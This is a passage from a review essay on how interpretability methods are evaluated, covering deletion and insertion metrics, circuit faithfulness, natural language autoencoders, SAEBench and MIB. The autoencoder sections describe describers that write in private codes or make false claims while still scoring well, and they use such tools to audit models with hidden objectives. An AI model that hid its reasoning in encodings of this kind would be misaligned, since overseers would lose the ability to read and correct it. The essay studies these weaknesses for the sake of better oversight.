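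Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. Insertion gets 80% of its score while the image is still far from anything the model saw in training, whereas deletion gets the same share on more natural images. Insertion may therefore mainly favor methods that quickly make the image look normal again.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one. The choice also favoured the paper's own method, which dominated on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion. The paper attributed the difference to its own maps being sharper and RISE's more spread out. The later measurements support its reason for preferring deletion, so a choice that favours its makers can still be well justified. But deletion's rankings also change the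 most with the replacement, so anyone who prefers deletion has to defend a replacement as well.

### Maximising the metric directly

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should design an explanation method and then score it, when a computer can search for the highest-scoring explanation. They call a metric solvable if such a search is possible.

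Their test case is a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An explanation ranks the $L$ words of a sentence by importance. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its answer, $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ the sentence without its $l$ most important words, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ a text with only those words. Two popular metrics are

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\big].$$

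An explanation should have high comprehensiveness ($\kappa$), because removing the important words should change the model's answer, and low sufficiency ($\sigma$), because those words alone should preserve it. Zhou and Shah maximise the difference, $\kappa - \sigma$.

The average sentence has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion ways, too many to try. The search therefore picks the most important word first, then the second, and so on, keeping only the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for random rankings. It was also slightly faster than LIME.

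If this metric measures the quality of an explanation, there is little reason to use LIME. If it doesn't, LIME's good score was never much of a reason to use LIME either. Either way, a high score from the search shows only that the search worked.

Tests of ordinary classifiers avoid this problem because the classifier is not given the correct labels. A metric such as $\kappa - \sigma$ depends only on the model and the input, and the explanation method already has both.

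The reasoning also works in reverse, since anyone can construct a metric that a given method will win. If $d(x)$ is the method's explanation of input $x$, the metric

$$m(x,e) = -\lVert e - d(x)\rVert$$

gives every explanation $e$ a better score the closer it is to $d(x)$, so the method itself gets a perfect score. Nobody would accept this metric, but some published ones come close. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output changes without it. One existing metric correlates a method's importance scores with exactly those changes, so occlusion gets a perfect 1.000 and LIME gets 0.527.

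Dembinsky and colleagues make a common criticism of interpretability research, that developers test a tool on the same quantity they trained it to optimise, so its score can rise without the tool becoming more useful. Natural language autoencoders and SAEs judged by reconstruction error are both open to this criticism.

Zhou and Shah looked for this kind of damage and found little. They tested the search on a metric they had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed to change the model's answer. The search did best, needing to remove 25.2% of words compared with LIME's 28.1%. They also trained models on altered reviews in which only words they had planted could predict the label. The search found every planted word when the additions were single words, but did slightly worse than LIME when they planted whole sentences in reviews of both classes. Optimising a metric can therefore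 produce good explanations, but showing this required tests other than the optimised metric.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the idea to deletion and insertion by training a second network to draw heat maps that maximise the score. They explicitly assume that the score measures something desirable. Their method averaged 0.494 (insertion area minus deletion area) over four image classifiers, compared with 0.455 for the next best method and 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other, where RISE came first.

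Møller and colleagues then checked other metrics. Their method needed to remove the smallest share of pixels to change a classifier's answer, 16.8% compared with 24.2% for RISE on one network. This metric closely resembles the one they optimised, and it replaced pixels with zeros, as their training sometimes did. Two other checks provide more independent evidence. Their maps changed less than those of the other methods when they added noise to the image, and changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights. These results make it less likely that the training merely exploited the metric, though a map could pass both checks and still rank the pixels wrongly. *Learn to Rank* (2026), another paper on learned heat maps, likewise reports additional metrics and a benchmark of labelled image regions to show that its method's gains are not artefacts of what it was trained to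 optimise.

### The same problem in circuits

Circuit researchers face similar choices when they disable parts of a model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including which kind of component to disable and what to put in its place. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

A well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test it, researchers disable the rest of the model and check whether the circuit still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". If they replace the other components' activations with averages over similar sentences, those components still supply what the sentences have in common, such as ordinary grammar, and the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.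 If they use zeros instead, the circuit loses that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that the test partly determines the task the circuit has to perform, and that reasonable variations in the test often produce very different faithfulness scores.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that a claim about circuits can depend on how the software breaks ties. They trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, and asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero had learned the same circuit. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) with the most connections in the circuit. The IoU of the two lists was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads.

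But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties in numerical order, so both lists could fill up with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the IoU fell to 0.028. A separate analysis, which scored the heads differently and had no ties at the cut-off, gave an IoU of 0.006, about the same as for random lists. A researcher could easily have published the original IoU in good faith as evidence that the two models work in the same way.

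Other results were less sensitive to how circuits were measured. Sheng and Fu compared the circuit sizes of models that had begun reinforcement learning from different starting points. The models ranked in the same order whether the analysis merged or separated two parts of each attention head. But for one type of circuit, the order changed when they altered how much accuracy the circuit could lose. They advise researchers to report the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

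### The case for letting builders design metrics

New kinds of explanation often need new metrics. The deletion test cannot score a written description of a unit, so researchers who wanted to compare descriptions had to invent another metric. Self-promotion was also not the only reason for the metrics in *RISE*. Like the critics of plausibility, the paper argued that human judgement cannot establish whether a heat map is faithful. If a metric and a method must share a goal, as Wang and Wang argue, the people who built the method are well placed to say what that goal is. But they can also dismiss any unfavourable metric as having the wrong goal.

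Builders often know best how their metric can fail, so Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, ask anyone who proposes a new metric to state its known failures and how a method could score well without being better. In their sample card, for the deletion metric, they warn that a method could choose pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. But they did not invent deletion, and much of what researchers know about its faults comes from outsiders. Oikarinen and colleagues did find such faults in their own metrics, but builders have less reason to look than outsiders do.

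Builders can also check their metric against existing ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) points out that a new metric is of no use if it merely reproduces an old ranking. The paper computes five established metrics on the same explanations and reports moderate correlations between its own metric and two of them, 0.45 and 0.43. A moderate correlation is reasonable for a metric that should measure something related but not identical, though it does not show which metric is right when they disagree.

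The best defence of these metrics is that a metric's origin does not settle whether it is valid. Deletion and insertion were introduced with RISE, but RISE no longer scores best on them. No other method could have overtaken RISE if the metrics had simply encoded it. The metrics may still favour the whole family of methods that hide parts of the image, since these generally did better than gradient methods on most of the networks that Møller and colleagues tested. Finding out whether a metric is valid requires testing it with corrupted explanations, known answers or random baselines, whoever designed it.

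### How often builders win on their own metrics

These experiments show that reasonable choices can reverse a ranking, but not how many published rankings depend on such choices. There appears to be no published count of how often new explanation methods win on metrics that their own developers invented or selected. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) reports that researchers often compare new heat-map methods on only a few of the available metrics, but it doesn't report how often the new methods win. Surveys have counted other things. For example, Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers in which one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence.

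The nearest count comes from biology. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They found pairs of methods that researchers had compared first in the paper introducing the newer method and again in later papers by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but only 64.3% of the later comparisons.

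Because the pairs were the same, the gap cannot come from authors choosing weaker rivals. The 64.3% also suggests that newer methods really were somewhat better on average. But the sample is small, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and the study measures bias from all sources combined, not only from the choice of metric. The gap may be larger or smaller in interpretability, where researchers have no agreed standard of success to limit their choices. A similar study of heat maps looks feasible, since the same few methods appear in many papers.

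There is even less evidence about intent. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn of "intentional or unintentional manipulation", but their main source is Wickstrøm and colleagues, who manipulated their own experiments to show that it could be done. Buchka and colleagues describe how bias can arise without dishonesty when researchers look for a bug after their new method does badly but accept a rival's bad result. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* adds that a method's creators know it better than the other methods and may favour it subconsciously.

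Suppose three methods are equally good and the winner under each metric setting is random. If the developer of one method fixes a single setting in advance, that method has a one in three chance of winning. If the developer tries three settings and reports the most favourable, the chance rises to $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%. Real settings are not independent, so the advantage would usually be smaller. Gaining it takes little intent, because the developer could sincerely believe that the last setting tried was the one that worked properly.

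## Natural language autoencoders, a method scored by its own training objective

If a method is usually judged by the score it is trained to improve, developers do not need to search for a favourable setting to get a good result. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a recent example. By November, other researchers had tested the score in several ways.

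### A describer and a rebuilder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English, then tries to recover the vector from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, receives the activation in place of an input word and writes the description. The other, the rebuilder, reads only this description and outputs a vector.

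If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2$. The builders scale all activations to length one. When the rebuilt vector also has length one,

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(h,\hat{h}),$$

so minimising the error is the same as maximising the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns more reward the closer the rebuilder gets to the original.

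At first the describer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The builders therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They train the describer to produce these guesses from activations, and the rebuilder to produce activations from the guesses. Then, during reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the describer's writing close to the style of the guesses.

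The builders report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their NLAs started at about 0.3–0.4 and reached 0.6–0.8.

This score is convenient because it requires no labeling and a computer can calculate it for any model. The builders also had some evidence that it tracks quality, since results on five tests with known answers improved as FVE rose, though on one only from 83% to 86%. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, describes reconstruction as the main criterion NLA users apply.

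### What the builders found and warned about

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled while FVE went up.

Even readable descriptions often contain confabulations, or false claims about the model's input. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The builders advise users to look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and to use other methods to confirm what they find.

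When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. They also tested a description suggesting that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, and reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

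An AI agent also used NLAs to audit a model with a hidden objective. With them, the agent could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. This is better evidence for NLAs than any FVE, because the agent could fail even if the reconstruction was good. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the root cause, only some of the behaviours it produced.

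### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the score would not drop if the second part were deleted or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. A false claim lowers the score only if its wording moves the rebuilt vector away from the original.

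In their extreme case, the describer writes in a private code, with strings such as "bagh kel kel 35", and the rebuilder has learned which direction in activation space each string stands for. The reconstruction could be perfect, but a human reader would learn nothing from the strings.

A code made of ordinary words would be harder to notice. A describer might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and its rebuilder would learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the rebuilder with one trained separately, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect on the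 reconstruction, so the drop was not simply the result of a worse rebuilder.

Full-sized NLAs show much less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points, and FVE fell only slightly. It should have fallen much further if the descriptions relied on a code that depended on exact wording. The initial training on ordinary summaries probably does much to prevent such a code, but the builders expect that enough further optimisation would eventually produce one.

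The rhyme experiment partly answers Šekrst and Geld, because the word "rabbit" had a predictable effect on the model. They accept that such edits show a causal connection, but not that the description correctly describes the activation's role. The builders also found that NLA descriptions mention testing more often when the model is being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might represent only that the prompt looks artificial, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about a test.

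They propose reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and testing a sample of the latter with the builders' own editing method. If changing a claim does not move the rebuilt vector, the score does not support that claim. If the vector does move, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This is a good use of the rebuilder, because it helps design experiments instead of being used to decide whether claims are true. They also propose that developers publish the error rate for claims that can be checked, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for those that cannot.

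### How many of the claims are true

In July, Zhang and Turner (2026) published the first results on how accurate an NLA's claims must be for it to score well. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, they replaced the guesses used in the initial training with false statements that Claude wrote about each passage, then trained the NLA in the usual way. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the passage, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from normal guesses. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's rate of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

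The false statements still carried some information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the false details often stayed close to the topic. Zhang and Turner suspect that these clues were enough for the rebuilder. In a side experiment, an NLA whose initial training used only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. They also found that training quickly removed pointless additions. When every initial guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. Training therefore selects for information about the activation, but a false sentence can carry that information.

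Dingeto tested individual claims in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depends on the general topic and not on particular facts. Many of those facts also seemed to be missing from the activation, so the describer may have fabricated them.

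Lek, Xia and colleagues (September 2026) measured usefulness and truth separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One judge model was given only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or how it continued. A second compared each claim in the description with the original text. A third checked the description for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing.

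They repeated the builders' training procedure on three open models. As FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions, but also less accurate and worse written. The correlation between FVE and a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects was 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 for the three models. In the four released NLAs they tested, 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions were not supported by the text. The first judge could use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

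These results differ from those in the original report, where the rate of false claims stayed flat. The difference may come from the models, since the builders studied Claude and the later researchers used much smaller ones. Zhang and Turner note that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details, far better than their own. Its FVE was lower than theirs, at 0.61.

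These error rates are all for claims about the text the model was reading. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what the model plans or believes, which matter most to auditors.

### True accounts against false rivals

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) compares two properties one might expect of descriptions. A description should fit its own activation better than it fits others, and a true description of an activation should fit it better than a false one. Training rewards the first property only indirectly and the second not at all, because it never compares two descriptions of the same activation.

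Denamganaï scored accounts of activations with the rebuilder of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The score for an account $c$ of activation $h$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and the vector the rebuilder produces from $c$. The NLA's own description of $h$ served as the true account. The first test compared it with descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

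In the second test, another language model changed one, two or four claims in the true account, leaving nearly all the wording the same. In one case, it changed the topic of a described question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. A judge model confirmed that each change altered the meaning. The true account now won only 56% to 64% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim, it won 60.2%, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

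This happens because the rebuilt vector is already about 22 degrees from the real activation, and changing one claim in the description widened that angle by only 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly paraphrasing the description without changing its meaning widened it by 1.78 degrees, so the paraphrase lowered the score far more than the false claim did.

The test favours the NLA because the rebuilder trained alongside the describer and the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But the test may also make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released NLA for this model lacked support in the text. Some of the altered claims may therefore have been false to begin with, and a comparison between two false claims should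 score near 0.5. The single-claim result also rests on only 35 conversations. It is good evidence that the score barely changes with small changes in meaning, but weaker evidence of how well the score separates true claims from false ones.

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions contain a private code by having a model from outside the pair rewrite them without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% of the distance to the vector rebuilt from another activation's description. This agrees with the builders' paraphrasing test, although the rewriting model came from the same family as the describer and could share some of its tendencies.

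### Changing the training

The critics disagree about what to fix. Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, would train the model under study instead of the describer. It adds small linear classifiers during training, which push the model to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. A separate classifier can then check what an NLA claims about those facts. On a model with 160 million parameters, RECAP raised the share of true statements about the chosen content from 0.06 to 0.44. The separate classifier ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

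Dingeto then inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. With RECAP, the classifier still ranked them correctly 95% of the time, but without it the classifier did no better than guessing. RECAP covers only facts that somebody chose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. It also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses it.

Lek and colleagues keep the describer but change its reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description is "left or right". This is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the rebuilder's best single guess is still the average, zero, so the description gets no reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the rebuilder also receives a noisy version of the activation and has to remove the noise. The description now helps because, if the noisy activation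 lies between right and up, it rules out up.

With this reward, 61–73% of claims were unsupported, compared with 78–84% for standard training on the same three models, and average usefulness improved about as much. Lek and colleagues designed both the method and the tests on which it did better, but did not train it on those tests, so the result is more convincing than a better reconstruction score would have been. Most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward does not penalise falsehood directly.

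*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested NLAs on tasks closer to auditing, using the open model Qwen3-8B. In one task, Qwen had to infer when a book was written. It usually did better when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the book excerpt, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but did not report when asked. In another task, Qwen answered competition problems from the MATH dataset without writing any steps, and a judge checked whether the NLA's description named a plausible method for reaching the answer.

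In Bazzani and Mossing's training comparison, every test improved during the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but results on MATH and on dating books declined. Some other results stayed flat, and others, such as finding a word that a model had been trained to hide, improved for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the rebuilder more may displace details useful to an auditor. A developer who used FVE to decide when to stop would therefore keep training after some useful information had begun to disappear.

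The researchers also added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Applying them throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA's description included false references to Berkeley and Loyola, while the description from the NLA trained with the added reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Applying them for just the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with little added vagueness, but the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the final claims, so part of the improvement may reflect how that model grades.

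### Who corrected whom

The earliest warning came from Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models and described them in March 2026. As Denamganaï recounts, the models' descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their own warnings along with the score in May. Two critical tests followed in July. In August, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that NLAs did not help predict how a model would respond to edited prompts. The other studies came out between September and November.

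Later researchers mostly measured problems that the builders had already identified. Their main correction was that false claims can increase during training, at least in smaller models. They could work quickly because Anthropic had released its training code and several trained NLAs. By contrast, Oikarinen and colleagues took about two years to publish faults in the metrics they had used for labelling units.

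The method's builders and critics also overlap. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original report, and Bazzani did the November work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Most of the August test's authors had also worked on NLAs. People close to the method published unfavourable results about it, which is evidence that insiders will look for faults too. But outsiders produced the results on false initial guesses, private codes and false rivals.

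By November, researchers had developed better tests and proposed several ways to improve training, and Bazzani and Mossing were advising others to evaluate NLAs on a wide range of tasks. But their improved NLA still trains mainly on reconstruction. They also report that NLAs are commonly used to audit models, including Claude Opus 4.8, before release.

One case is too few to tell how often such correction happens. NLAs came from a leading laboratory, were presented as a way to put a model's thoughts into words, and took little enough compute to retrain on small models. Researchers might not test a less prominent method. The case also doesn't show that outsiders would have chosen a better score at the start, since some of them introduced their own measures together with their own remedies. Even for NLAs, outside researchers could test only part of what Anthropic reported, because it released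 NLAs for open models, while its most striking examples came from Claude.

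## Shared benchmarks, outside evaluators and formal standards

The researchers who tested NLAs chose their own measures, and some proposed remedies that scored well on those measures. One response is to have the measures chosen by people who have no method in the comparison. In an ordinary paper on a new explanation method, the developers set the task and the metric, hold the correct answers and run the scoring themselves.

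Three recent projects divide the work differently. SAEBench is a public suite of tests for SAEs. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores methods for finding circuits and concepts in language models. A competition, the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, was later based on it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest to predict whether a model that solves a mathematics problem would still solve it with different numbers.

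| Arrangement | Who sets the task | Who sets the metric | Who holds the answers | Who runs the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods paper | Developer | Developer | Developer, if there are any | Developer |
| SAEBench | Benchmark designers | Benchmark designers | Everyone (the labels are public) | Anyone, with shared code |
| MIB and the shared task | Benchmark designers | Benchmark designers | Benchmark designers, for a private test set | Benchmark designers |
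| AIMO challenge | Organisers | Organisers | Organisers | Organisers |

### DARPA's plan for common problems

An earlier and much larger project also tried to separate builders from evaluators. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme on explainable AI. Eleven teams developed methods, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions such a user might ask, including when the system fails and how to correct an error.

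DARPA's programme description, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, names two areas for challenge problems: recognising events of interest in multimedia data and making decisions for an autonomous system. The teams were to start with their own test problems and later move to common ones. In a 2021 retrospective, the people who ran the programme call the common problems the original plan, and the evaluations they describe are user studies that the teams designed and ran themselves. The planned head-to-head comparison therefore seems not to have taken place.

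An outside evaluator can still improve these studies, for example by insisting on proper controls. But if each team picks its own task, nobody can tell which of the eleven methods is best.

### Eight scores for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench fixes the tasks and leaves the scoring to whoever wants to run it. Karvonen and colleagues designed it to take no more than one or two hours per SAE, with a single script for all the tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics in four groups:

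| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Interpretability | Auto-interpretability score |
| Reconstruction | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Disentanglement | Removing a misleading cue, disturbing one category only, editing one attribute of a city, unlearning |

Feature absorption is a side effect of training for sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both whenever a text mentions a pig. It can activate just one if the "pig" feature represents both concepts and the "mammal" feature comes to mean "mammals except pigs". Similarly, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might be active on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason. The unlearning test suppresses features that are active mostly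 on biology texts, then checks whether the model does worse on questions about hazardous biology but not on other subjects.

The results justify using more than one metric. The Matryoshka design, which learns nested sets of features from broad to detailed, came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. It was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and auto-interpretability scores, but in most designs it made absorption worse and misleading cues harder to remove.

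A developer who uses SAEBench can no longer invent a convenient metric, and readers will notice if one of its eight metrics is missing. However, the suite's designers had also helped to develop five of the seven SAE designs it compared. Neel Nanda, who helped to choose the metrics, had co-written the proposals for Matryoshka, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU, and the suite's three other designers had helped to develop P-annealing. One of these five was likely to come first whatever the metrics, so Matryoshka's success is not by itself a sign of favouritism. The choice of metrics may still have helped Matryoshka, because people who care about disentanglement are likely both to build SAEs for it and to include tests of it.

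SAEBench also compares SAEs only with one another, although Karvonen and colleagues report that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. The metrics that use human labels cover only a small share of an SAE's features, because few concepts have reliable labels. Some conclusions depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage at removing misleading cues was clear on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model but did not appear on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

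### Circuits of every size

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares different kinds of methods on the same tasks. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues chose two heavily studied tasks, simple arithmetic and the sentences about John and Mary. They added two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had hardly studied them. If everyone works on the same few tasks, methods can improve on those tasks without improving in general.

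One track is for methods that find circuits. To test a circuit, the benchmark's software replaces everything outside it with the activations the model would have had on a different, fixed input. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for that other input. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

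where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit. Then $f$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the preference.

A larger circuit usually recovers more, so a method's score could depend on where its developer chose to stop. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by asking for circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that the circuit may contain, from 0.1% to 100%. They compute two scores:

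$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is the best score. The two can conflict because some components work against the right answer. A circuit that omits them may have a faithfulness of 1.5, which raises CPR above 1 but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD. Earlier researchers used "faithfulness" for both goals, sometimes in the same study.

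Averaging over circuit sizes avoids an arbitrary choice of size but requires an arbitrary choice of how to weight the sizes. Circuits with more than half of the model's connections account for half of the area, and those with less than 1% account for only a hundredth, so the score depends mostly on circuits far too large for anyone to read. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained 1% of the connections could still get a CMD of about 0.01, which would look excellent.

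The best method on average was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one connection carried a different value. It comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov. They argued that researchers should judge circuits by faithfulness rather than by overlap with a previously found circuit. Hanna and Belinkov later helped build the benchmark, which scores circuits by faithfulness.

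Their argument is good regardless of who makes it, and a method invented outside the team could have won. But the design favours some methods. On the John-and-Mary task with GPT-2, a simpler version of EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement as the benchmark to look for circuits, and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the first version searches under nearly the same conditions as the test.

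The model with a known circuit provides a check, scored by AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the circuit's real connections above the others. The main version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, behind simple EAP with averages at 0.78 and another version of EAP-IG at 0.81. Random scores got 0.44. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly, which EAP only approximates, got 0.28, though Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method. The method that came first on faithfulness was therefore not the best at finding the true circuit in this model, though one small model is not enough to overturn the main ranking.

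### Testing a human account of the computation

The other track is closer to the question of human concepts. The designers write down a simple procedure that the model might follow, and entrants look for the part of the activations that corresponds to one step. For addition, the step is carrying the one. To test a proposed location, the software runs the model on "17 + 25" but replaces the activations at that location with those from "30 + 47", which has no carry. If the location holds the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

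This is a much stronger test than Network Dissection's, because a concept that the model represents but doesn't use will fail it, though people still supply the concepts. All the methods did badly at finding the carry, and on Gemma they did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues accept that there may be no carry to find. If so, the low scores would not be evidence against the methods, just as a low score on a fixed list of concepts may reflect the choice of concepts.

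Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger invented before co-leading the benchmark, performed best on this track. DAS learns directions in activation space by maximising the same score that the benchmark reports, on separate training data. Mueller and colleagues say its success is unsurprising and treat it as a target for methods that learn without training on the score. SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions, even when a similarly trained procedure selected the features. This result is evidence about whether to use SAEs at all, which a suite that compares only SAEs cannot provide.

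The benchmark concentrates on tasks that a model does well, and the second track drops every example that the model gets wrong. Neither track therefore tests Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that explanations also be faithful to the model's errors.

### Four teams and ten methods

The benchmark's designers keep a test set private and run a public leaderboard for results on it. The private John-and-Mary sentences use names that do not occur in the public data, so an entrant cannot do well by memorising that data.

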